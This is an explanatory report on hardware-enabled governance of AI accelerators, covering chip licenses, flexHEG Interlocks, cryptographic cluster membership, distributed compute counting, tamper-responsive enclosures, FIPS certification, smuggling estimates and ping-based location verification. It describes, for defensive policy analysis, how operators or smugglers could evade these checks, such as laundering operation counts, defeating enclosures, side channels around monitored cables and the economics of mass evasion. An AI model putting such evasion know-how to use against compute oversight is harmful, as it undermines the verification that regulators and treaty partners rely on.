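Nvidia denied that its chips have any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. The next week it published a longer reply in English and Chinese. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the reply also urged US policymakers to drop proposals for tracking and disabling features. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It cites the Clipper chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner chooses whether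 to use it. Nvidia instead compares a built-in control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

Secrecy is the easiest concern to address. CNAS argues that licenses and verification need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. The licensing designs also involve no remote signal to the chip. Petrie chose expiring permissions because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. If the design is public, outsiders can examine it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Developers could build on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source designs for a root of trust.

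Open designs can still hide flaws. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards that anyone could read. The paper recommends that rival states design the system together and justify each choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. In the paper's illustrative figures, this duplication raises overhead from 5% to 10%. It would also give each bloc a new kill switch, since either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors with a two-thirds vote, which would avoid this problem if the blocs could agree on who supplies the third.

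Nvidia's point about single points of failure applies most directly to the keys that sign licenses. A thief who obtained them could unlock every chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places, using a separate key for each batch of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. These precautions reduce the danger, but chips that need no license don't face it. Nvidia's firmware-signing key already carries some of the same risk, although an owner can decline to install an update.

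The proposed answers to the remaining worry, about power, are to have several approvers and a baseline rule set that nobody can revoke. Aarne and Petrie describe this baseline as a fallback and a "bill of rights." If the approvers cut a country off, its chips would keep running at reduced speed. That speed is hard to choose, because the approvers would lose most of their leverage if it were too high and the guarantee would be worth little if it were too low. Repairing a security hole in the baseline would also require the cooperation of the chips' users.

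These answers could work for a treaty in which the buyer's own government is one of the approvers. They help much less with export controls. If the US government alone decided on licenses for chips in China, publishing the design would show the Chinese government that the chips had no secret backdoor, but would also confirm that the US could switch them off.

### A processor on the data path

A plain license either allows all work or blocks all of it. Enforcing a narrower rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, requires information about what the chip is doing. In the flexHEG design, the Guarantee Processor collects that information from inside a protective enclosure.

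Petrie and Aarne's most robust version places the component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. They call a component in this position an Interlock. It can read incoming instructions and detect which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with. In a large training run, this traffic reveals that thousands of chips are working on one model, which is not apparent from the matrix multiplications on a single accelerator.

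The Interlock does not monitor the arithmetic inside the accelerator. The Guarantee Processor could check it by repeating a random sample of the calculations and comparing the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be powerful enough to check one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, which takes about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. With this method, the accelerator's maker would not have to reveal as much of the design.

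Ansari compares this with other ways of metering a chip. Petrie's security blocks provide redundancy, but they are scattered across the whole chip with no single protective boundary. A Guarantee Processor in an enclosure is easier to harden physically, but the whole scheme depends on that one component. Adapting the chip's existing counters is the weakest option but costs the least. Ansari suggests starting with the counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and reserving the enclosed processor for cases that need more assurance.

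### Fixing which chips may work together

Guarantee Processors can also use encryption to control the membership of a cluster. Petrie and Aarne's procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which, using each chip's unique ID.
2. Each Guarantee Processor finds its chip's recipients in the declaration and obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connection or from a table stored on the device.
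3. It generates a random session key and encrypts a copy for each recipient, so that only those chips can open it.
4. The recipients decrypt the key and use it to read everything the sender transmits.

Suppose an approved cluster has 1,000 chips and the operator wires in one more. The extra chip receives only scrambled data, and the approved chips reject whatever it sends. This enforces RAND's "fixed set" with cryptography, so the physical wiring no longer determines which chips can work together.

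If an outside authority approves the connections, it learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. That could help a treaty body, but many operators would consider the layout sensitive. The stored table avoids revealing it. The procedure also has a security weakness. To save time, each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so a single compromised recipient could read the sender's traffic and impersonate the sender. Some network switches do calculations on the data passing through them, so they would need their own Guarantee Processors.

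### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost from the number of operations that encryption requires. AES-256, a standard cipher, takes roughly 50 operations per byte. Authentication, which lets the recipient detect altered data, adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second, and its NVLink connections carry up to 900 × 10^9 bytes per second. The share of the chip's computing power needed to encrypt that traffic is therefore:

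(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) = 0.034, or about 3%

The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Traffic on an H100 | Gigabytes per second | Equivalent share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink, between nearby GPUs | 900 | 3% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 | 11% |

(Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake. Their stated result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes per second.)

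Encryption adds the least overhead on the PCIe route, but an Interlock there, like a monitor on the network card, would miss the NVLink traffic. Encrypting memory adds the most overhead, though an enclosure large enough to hold both the chip and its memory would reduce the need for it. If these shares translated directly into cost, NVLink encryption would fit within the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation, but memory encryption would not.

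The estimates cover only the arithmetic, which dedicated circuits could do without taking time from the accelerator. Delays and lost bandwidth may matter more. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of link capacity on the B200 that was several times the 3% in the table. An Interlock would also have to inspect the traffic as it encrypts it. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

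### Counting operations across a cluster

Regulators often use the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of the resulting model's capabilities. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers currently report these figures themselves. A developer with its own data center could report that 80% of its chips were serving customers when all of them were training one model. It could also describe successive stages of a single run as unrelated projects.

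Recording every instruction would expose both tricks, but the records would be enormous. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte every second. Their alternative keeps one number for each accelerator. It has four steps:

1. The operator turns every accelerator off and on again, which erases data left over from earlier work.
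2. Each Interlock creates a new session ID for its accelerator and sets that accelerator's count to zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, the Interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every source it knows about and the operations each has performed.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any new sources to its own log. For a source already on the list, it keeps whichever count is higher.

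The separate entries prevent double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. The two accelerators have performed only 3,000 operations between them. Separate entries give the right answer:

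| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The final log counts every operation that could have influenced the data. This count can be higher than the number that did, because each accelerator's count includes everything it has done since it was last switched on. The log can also miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

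Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a million sources take 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. It adds about 3% to a one-gigabyte transfer, but it would double the size of a 30-megabyte message. Very large clusters might therefore need intermediate machines that summarize the counts for groups of accelerators, which Petrie and Aarne also suggest.

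The method assumes that each Interlock has an accurate count of its own accelerator's computation. Petrie and Aarne mention performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip and power readings as possible sources for this count. Nvidia's confidential mode currently disables the performance counters, and power readings give only an approximation.

### Laundering a count through outside data

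A developer could stop a run just below the limit, copy the half-trained model to an ordinary disk, restart the accelerators and load the model again as if it were new data. The count would then restart from zero. To prevent this, the Interlock has to treat everything from outside the cluster as untrusted.

One option is an audit, in which the Interlock logs the hash of the incoming data and an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and signs a statement that people produced it. The other is a delay, in which the Interlock accepts data only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash a certain time earlier. Small amounts of data could enter without an audit or a delay, which a chatbot would need in order to answer users immediately, but the log would record the accumulated total.

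Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that halts each workload at 10^26 operations and imposes a three-month delay. They calculate that reaching 10^27 operations would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The minimum is actually 27 months plus the time the runs take, because ten runs have only nine delays between them. The total would reach 30 months if each run lasted about nine days. The developer could use its chips for other projects during the delays, so it would lose only time.

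The delay can be much shorter if the aim is to discourage splitting a run between clusters that work at the same time. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so holding outside data for even a few seconds might slow the run considerably. The Interlock could hold the data itself if it had enough memory.

### Operations as a proxy for capability

A developer that waited 27 months might no longer need 10^27 operations, because better algorithms let a new model match an older one with less computation. This also makes a count of operations a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

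Ansari counts such gains among the main threats to governing AI through computation. For example, Petrie and Aarne report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips over 56 days. Meta's Llama 3 run took about as long on roughly eight times as many GPUs. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to Llama 3's 405 billion, but it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment.

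A regulator could respond by lowering the limit over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 10^25 two years later. With updatable rules, changing the limit on every chip would be technically simple if enough approvers signed the change. But there are also reasons to raise the limit. Ansari notes that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit covers more and more models, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26. A limit low enough to cover efficient frontier models could burden many developers whose models pose little risk.

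Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, can produce a capable model with relatively few operations of its own. The distributed count would include the larger model's operations if both models ran on metered chips, because the answers would carry the larger model's log. But many developers now train on text that other models wrote. If every model inherited the counts of all the models that contributed to its data, even modest ones could have enormous totals.

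A count of training operations also leaves out computation that a model uses after training. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models achieved impressive benchmark results by using more computation to produce each answer. A developer can therefore get better results from a model without adding to its training count. Measuring capability directly would avoid these problems, but someone would have to test the model, whereas a chip can count operations whatever their purpose.

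A limit on a developer's total computing, enforced through license allowances, would cover more than a limit on each training run. Petrie's licenses count clock cycles whether the chip is training a model, answering users or running the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

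## How enclosures resist, record and respond to tampering

Someone who can reach an accelerator's circuits with tools may be able to read its keys, falsify its operation count or disconnect the Guarantee Processor that checks its license. A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the hardware that resists, records or responds to such tampering. For decades, manufacturers have built such enclosures around the small processors that banks and governments use to protect encryption keys. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat than these processors and break down often enough that technicians have to open the servers.

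### When evidence is enough

A regulator checking how a company used its chips last year can wait for an inspection. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed.

Detecting tampering later is not enough to protect secrets such as model weights, because it cannot undo a theft. The device has to erase them before an intruder reaches them.

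Promises about future use are even harder to enforce. Suppose a state agrees not to train any model above a certain size on its chips for five years, then openly abandons the agreement in the second year. It has no reason to hide the broken enclosures from inspectors. Erasing the keys would not necessarily stop it either, since an accelerator can do arithmetic without a signing key. To enforce the promise against such a state, the enclosure has to permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can remove the controls.

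### Seals and cameras

A tamper-evident seal is a fastening that is very hard to open and refit without leaving a mark. The installer records its appearance, and an inspector later compares the seal with that record. Cameras record who approached the hardware and when. Nuclear inspectors use both seals and cameras, and Petrie and Aarne expect them to be fairly simple to adapt to data centers, which typically have cameras already. This approach needs no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery.

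However, the operator owns the existing cameras and could switch one off or edit the footage. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access, along with attestation covering the whole data center.

A practiced attacker may also learn to refit a seal without leaving a visible mark. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals are apparently breakable, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection. An attacker who visibly marks only 1 seal in 100 would still mark about 100 seals while opening 10,000 enclosures.

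A seal reveals tampering only when someone examines it, so a compromised chip could keep signing false reports until the next inspection. A seal also does not reveal whether someone has measured signals through the wall of the enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore always combines seals with other defenses against tampering.

### Sensors that trigger erasure or destruction

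A tamper-responsive enclosure continuously monitors itself for signs of tampering. In one common design, a thin conductor runs back and forth through the walls, so cutting through them is likely to break or disturb it. A circuit inside measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance and treats an abnormal reading as an attack. Another design sends radio signals around the interior and detects changes in how they reflect. Petrie and Aarne cite such a prototype, but its developers had tested it only against metal probes. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature.

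The simplest response is to erase secrets. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and colleagues propose that the enclosure wipe the accelerator and the Guarantee Processor, including the private key that signs reports. The verifier also needs to know this has happened, in case the operator puts a compromised accelerator back into use. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any device that stops sending it.

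Permanent disablement requires physical damage. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to cause it:

- Capacitors charge up during normal operation and, when the sensors detect tampering, release a voltage that destroys critical circuits. The accelerator's silicon stays the same, so this could suit existing chips.
- Antifuses are tiny links that start out open and close permanently under high voltage. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only while they are in the right pattern. The chip maker would have to design them in from the start.
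- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the chip's surface. This is the most experimental of the three.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported tests that used explosives to try to destroy the P100, a much older Nvidia GPU. Four of the eight setups destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk described the approach as suitable for immediate deployment. It also listed the permits, staff training, containment and transport tests that a real product would need, which would be demanding for a data center with 100,000 GPUs. The testers set off the charges themselves, so the experiments did not show whether a tamper sensor could trigger the destruction in time.

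False alarms are expensive when the response is irreversible. If 0.1% of enclosures triggered by mistake each year, a data center with 100,000 individually enclosed chips would lose 100 chips a year. Less sensitive sensors would save some of those chips but would also make tampering easier to hide. IBM's 4769, a security card for encryption keys, becomes permanently inoperable if its sensors detect a possible attack. Its owner therefore has to keep it within specified ranges of temperature, humidity and air pressure at all times.

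The sensors need power even when the device is unplugged, such as in a warehouse or on a truck, so the enclosure needs a battery. The designer must decide what happens when that battery runs down. Treating this as an attack destroys a working chip, while ignoring it leaves the enclosure unmonitored for a time.

### Enclosures that generate their own key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery because it derives a secret key from a physical object instead of storing it. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between any two chips, even when they share a design. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) describes how a circuit can amplify these differences into a fingerprint of the silicon. The fingerprint exists only while the circuit is measuring it, so someone who examines the chip with the power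 off finds no stored key.

The same principle can apply to an enclosure, for example by measuring a conductive mesh in its walls:

1. After sealing the enclosure, the manufacturer measures the mesh and derives a key from the result.
2. The manufacturer uses this key to encrypt data that the device needs, such as its signing key.
3. Whenever the device starts, it measures the mesh again, derives the same key and decrypts the data.
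4. If someone has cut through the mesh, the measurements differ, the device derives the wrong key and the data stays encrypted.

O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring this approach because it protects the device while the power is off. Once started, the device can also keep probing the enclosure for signs of tampering.

That continued probing is important because deriving the key may take seconds, while Petrie and Aarne think some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key also passes through the device's circuits while in use, and an attacker who reaches those circuits might read it. One defense is to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach the circuits without first destroying the mesh.

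A PUF must also produce the same key despite electrical noise and temperature changes, which is difficult because an AI server may be cold at one startup and hot at the next. If the measurements drift too far, the device can't reproduce the key and loses access to its data.

For promises about future use, the greatest weakness is that the accelerator remains undamaged. To prevent its further use, the encrypted data would have to include something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware or settings tuned to that chip. But firmware is normally the same on every chip of a given model. Petrie and Aarne point out that one employee of the chip maker could leak a copy, which an attacker could use on every device it had opened. A PUF can protect a signing key well, but against a state it is a poor substitute for destroying the chip.

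### Certified hardware

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that handle encryption keys. Level 4, the highest of its four levels, requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys. According to Tech Monitor, IBM's 4758 card was the first product to reach Level 4. IBM claimed that the card erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold.

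Later Level 4 products include the 4769 (NIST's *Certificate #4079*, 2021) and the 4770 (NIST's *Certificate #4558*, 2023), which are also cards that plug into a server. Another manufacturer, Private Machines, makes larger enclosures. Its ENFORCER R1 (NIST's *Certificate #3932*) is a standalone device that immediately erases its secrets after physical tampering. A vendor listing, HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, describes the related ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server with a Level 4 certificate.

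In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at this level, all from IBM or Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers had once extracted a key from the older IBM 4758 without breaching its enclosure. They exploited a flaw in the commands that the card's software accepted, which an enclosure does not protect against.

All of these certificates were issued under versions of the standard that are now out of date. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved on September 21, 2026 to a historical list, which federal agencies should not use for new purchases. The change does not make the old devices weaker, but the newer FIPS 140-3 adds tests at its higher levels for attacks that do not open the device, such as measuring its power use. The 4769's certificate lists mitigation of such "other attacks" as not applicable.

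Manufacturers are now certifying products under the new standard. Utimaco, which makes security modules for encryption keys, announced a Level 3 certificate in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. The ENFORCER R2 was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which does not state a level. NIST's *IUT list* (2026) showed 225 products in laboratory testing on November 28, 2026, and none was an Nvidia GPU. Products leave this list once the laboratory submits its report, so a GPU at a later stage would not appear.

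Several products had been on the list since March 2024, more than two and a half years. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, which found that a new generation of accelerators makes the previous one obsolete for frontier work in 2.7 to 3.9 years. A certificate for a particular accelerator could therefore arrive near the end of that accelerator's useful life. It would make more sense to certify a small security processor and a standard enclosure that could serve several generations of accelerators.

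The Level 4 devices show that a commercial enclosure can detect tampering and erase keys. However, a certificate for key erasure would not show that an enclosure can permanently disable a powerful accelerator, and the existing cards are much easier to cool than such an accelerator.

### Getting the heat out

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and the four GPUs in an NVL72 tray can together produce 4,800 watts. A tamper-resistant enclosure has to let all of this heat out while still blocking physical access.

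One option is to place the security layer between the chip and the metal plate that cools it. The extra temperature difference across this layer is:

temperature rise = power × thickness / (conductivity × area)

Suppose the chip has a surface of 16 square centimeters and the layer is a tenth of a millimeter thick. Ordinary plastic conducts about 0.2 watts per meter per degree, so the temperature rise would be:

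(1,200 × 0.0001) / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C

No chip would survive this temperature rise. A material that conducted heat 25 times better would reduce the rise to 15 °C, but the cooling system would still have to offset it. The layer therefore has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, and still contain a mesh dense enough to detect an intrusion.

The other option is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure as well and let air or liquid carry the heat through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest that air could pass through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. Radio sensors would monitor the foam's shape, so removing or piercing it would set off the alarm. But air-cooled trays are taller than those that bring liquid directly to the chips, so fewer GPUs fit in a rack and the cables must be longer, which adds cost and delay.

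With liquid cooling, pipes could enter the enclosure through a similar barrier, or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. A closed loop removes the openings for coolant but puts more plumbing, and probably a pump, out of technicians' reach. A leak that takes minutes to repair on an ordinary server could require opening the enclosure.

### Hardware that needs repair

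Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run gives a rough idea of how often accelerators fail. Of its 466 interruptions, 419 were unexpected. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run used 16,384 GPUs, so the yearly rate for each was:

327 / (16,384 × 54/365) = 0.135

The table applies this rate to enclosures of different sizes. The last column gives the number of enclosures an attacker would have to defeat to control 10,000 GPUs.

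| Boundary | GPUs inside | Hardware faults per year | Average time between faults | Enclosures to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.13 | 7.4 years | 10,000 |
| NVL72 tray | 4 | 0.54 | 22 months | 2,500 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 9.7 | 5 weeks | 139 |
| Building | 100,000 | 13,500 | 39 minutes | 1 |

These figures are approximate. The Llama 3 run used 2024-era servers with eight H100s each, and newer racks may be more or less reliable. The count includes faults in the network outside the servers and omits faults that did not interrupt training. Some faults may have needed only a restart.

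The share of faults that permanently disable a GPU matters a lot for a sealed rack, which would have about 39 faults over four years. If every fault permanently disabled one GPU, the rack would lose more than half of its 72. If only one in ten did, it would lose about four, and the operator could plan for this by installing spares. Petrie and Aarne compare this approach to solid-state drives, which include extra memory to replace regions that wear out. They expect it to work better in an NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where the chips form a grid and one failure can disrupt the routes between the others.

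Without spares, technicians would have to open a rack every few weeks. Each visit would require breaking a seal or switching off the tamper response, and would give a dishonest operator a routine excuse to get inside. Petrie and Aarne recommend strict procedures for maintenance access. A verifier might require its own representative to watch each repair and fit a new seal. At 10 visits per rack per year, a data center with 1,400 racks would need 14,000 supervised visits a year, or about 38 a day.

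### Chip, tray, rack or building

An enclosure around a single chip rarely needs opening, because the operator can replace the whole unit when it fails. The manufacturer can also seal it early in the supply chain, before a smuggler or dishonest operator can get it. Tampering with circuits inside the chip would probably require advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rebuild microscopic wiring. But a chip-level enclosure has the tightest space and cooling constraints and requires the chip maker's help.

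All data leaving the enclosure also needs encryption. On Hopper servers running in the eight-GPU confidential mode, a barrier around each chip would leave the unencrypted traffic between GPUs exposed. Blackwell and Vera Rubin encrypt these links, so small enclosures are more practical for them.

A tray or rack enclosure can follow standard dimensions, so one design could fit several kinds of accelerator. It can also protect the cables between the chips inside. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to develop and deploy for these reasons. However, larger enclosures have more surface to protect and need more repairs, and an attacker gains more from each successful break-in.

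The building is the largest enclosure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites to protect AI models from advanced state attackers and finds that companies could build them today with proven technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also draws the boundary around the whole data center. Its design records hashes of all data entering or leaving and assumes that physical monitoring prevents any data from taking another route.

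MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines that assumption. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, looked for ways to stop hidden communication that bypasses the monitored cables. It proposes adding enclosures and sensors to existing hardware, backed by surprise inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. This was a three-week study on paper, so the estimate still needs testing in a working data center.

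These boundaries can also work together. A locked and monitored room makes it harder to bring in the tools needed to attack a chip, while a chip-level enclosure limits what an intruder can do once inside the room. Staff can then open the building for ordinary repairs without exposing the most important keys.

### Timelines and prototypes

CNAS recommended starting with firmware licenses, then making chips tamper-evident, and finally working toward tamper-proof chips that would need fewer inspections. It also wanted the US government to offer a public prize for finding security weaknesses in existing AI chips.

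In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that developing a tamper-evident enclosure to add to existing hardware would take two to ten person-years of work and produce usable results within one to three years. For features built into the accelerator, they estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years, which combines one to four years to change all the leading designs with Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones.

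| Estimate | Assumed start | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, adequate hardware security | January 2024 | July 2025 to January 2028 |
| Petrie and Aarne, retrofitted tamper-evident enclosure | April 2025 | April 2026 to April 2028 |
| Petrie and Aarne, integrated features displace older chips | April 2025 | Late 2028 to early 2033 |

The assumed starting dates are optimistic, because each estimate counts from the start of serious work rather than a report's publication. If chip makers began the integrated design in December 2026, the last range would move to between August 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the largest data center projects. The integrated version cannot meet that goal by their own figures, so retrofitting is the only realistic route for chips that companies are installing now.

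Development has been slow. The earliest date in the CNAS estimate passed in July 2025, and nine months later Ansari still listed flexHEG among the ideas without a working prototype. The startup TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h describes its product as preventing even nanometer-scale changes to a chip, but this is the company's own account. The architecture proposed in the system overview is at an earlier stage, and its designers are still inviting critics to find flaws on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

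Lack of funding may be part of the problem. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that companies are unlikely to develop this technology in time on their own, and proposes a three-year program funded with about $30 million. The program would aim to produce a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions, which industry would then develop into a product. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. They prioritize tamper evidence over tamper resistance, partly because they expect companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to protect their model weights.

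Even a good prototype would need extensive attack testing. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it difficult to estimate what each additional device would cost to open. For a laboratory that spent $10 million opening its first enclosure, opening 10,000 would cost about $11 million in total if each additional one cost $100, but about $1 billion if each cost $100,000. Testers who stopped after the first successful break-in could not tell which estimate was closer, so they would need enough enclosures to find out how quickly the cost falls.

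## Governing chips that many customers own

When a chip maker sells accelerators outright, each buyer holds them privately and has unlimited time to tamper with them. It can buy spares and ruin them while learning how to copy a signing key or get around a license check. It can also claim that missing chips have failed, because some accelerators always do. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, an owner of 10,000 GPUs would have about 1,350 hardware faults a year. If one fault in ten permanently disabled a GPU, a report of 135 dead chips a year would raise no suspicion, even if some of those chips were running in another country.

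The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls for the Commerce Department, may not know who owns the chips. It relies on exporters to check buyers against a list of restricted organizations. A smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, according to CNAS, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

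The best current estimate of chip smuggling to China comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100. The estimate combines two separate ones. The first starts from the chips that indictments and journalists allege went missing outside China, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles.

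| Estimate, through the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From missing chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is roughly a third of the AI computing power in China. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central guess is that only a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered.

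Two cases account for over 80% of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about 80,000 chips, worth $2.5 billion, through a front company. In the other case, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

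If the list is representative, most smuggled chips pass through a few very large buyers, and a regulator could address much of the smuggling by watching several dozen companies. But large schemes may be easier to notice, and reporters have also found dozens of sellers in China offering chips in much smaller lots.

### When mass evasion pays

The Supermicro figures come to about $31,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. That leaves a margin of roughly $16,000 to $31,000 per chip to cover all the costs of smuggling, including defeating any hardware-enabled mechanism.

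As with opening enclosures, that last cost combines a fixed cost for finding a method that works, including laboratory time and ruined chips, with a cost per chip for applying it. Evasion pays when:

number of chips × (margin − cost per chip) > fixed cost

The table assumes a margin of $20,000 and a fixed cost of $10 million.

| Cost per chip | Chips needed to recover the fixed cost |
|---|---|
| $100 | About 500 |
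| $10,000 | 1,000 |
| $19,000 | 10,000 |
| $20,000 or more | No number is enough |

Doubling the fixed cost to $20 million would raise the first figure only to about 1,000 chips, a small fraction of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. Raising the cost per chip above the margin makes the scheme unprofitable at any size. The fixed cost also becomes a weaker deterrent over time, because whoever finds a method can sell it to other owners or publish it. A flaw that anyone can exploit with software is therefore the worst outcome for a regulator. A method that needs a specialist and expensive equipment for every chip may do little harm, even if a laboratory has shown that it works.

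Smugglers also pay for the chips they ruin. If smuggled chips resell for twice their purchase price, a smuggler who destroys half of them makes no profit. At 1.5 times the price, destroying a third wipes out the profit. An enclosure that destroys the chip when someone opens it could therefore defeat commercial smuggling even if it doesn't work every time.

These sums apply to people who smuggle for profit. A government that wants chips for a military laboratory might pay several times the market price, and the mechanism would then have to cost far more to defeat.

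### Measuring distance by the speed of a reply

Location verification is the mechanism that governments and researchers have discussed most for chips with many owners. The usual design adds a timer to the challenge used in attestation. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge, and the time until the chip's signed reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond, and have to travel both ways:

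maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If signals travel over fiber, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Radio signals travel through air faster, at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, so a cautious verifier would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometers away, which still rules out Hong Kong.

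Indirect cable routes, busy networks and the time the chip spends signing all lengthen the delay. A chip can therefore seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem closer unless its key has left the chip. A slow reply is inconclusive, so the verifier should repeat the test and keep the fastest result. A second landmark narrows the possible area to the overlap between two circles.

The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the same city in under 2 milliseconds to prove it was still in Vietnam. The chip could take longer than that just to sign its reply.

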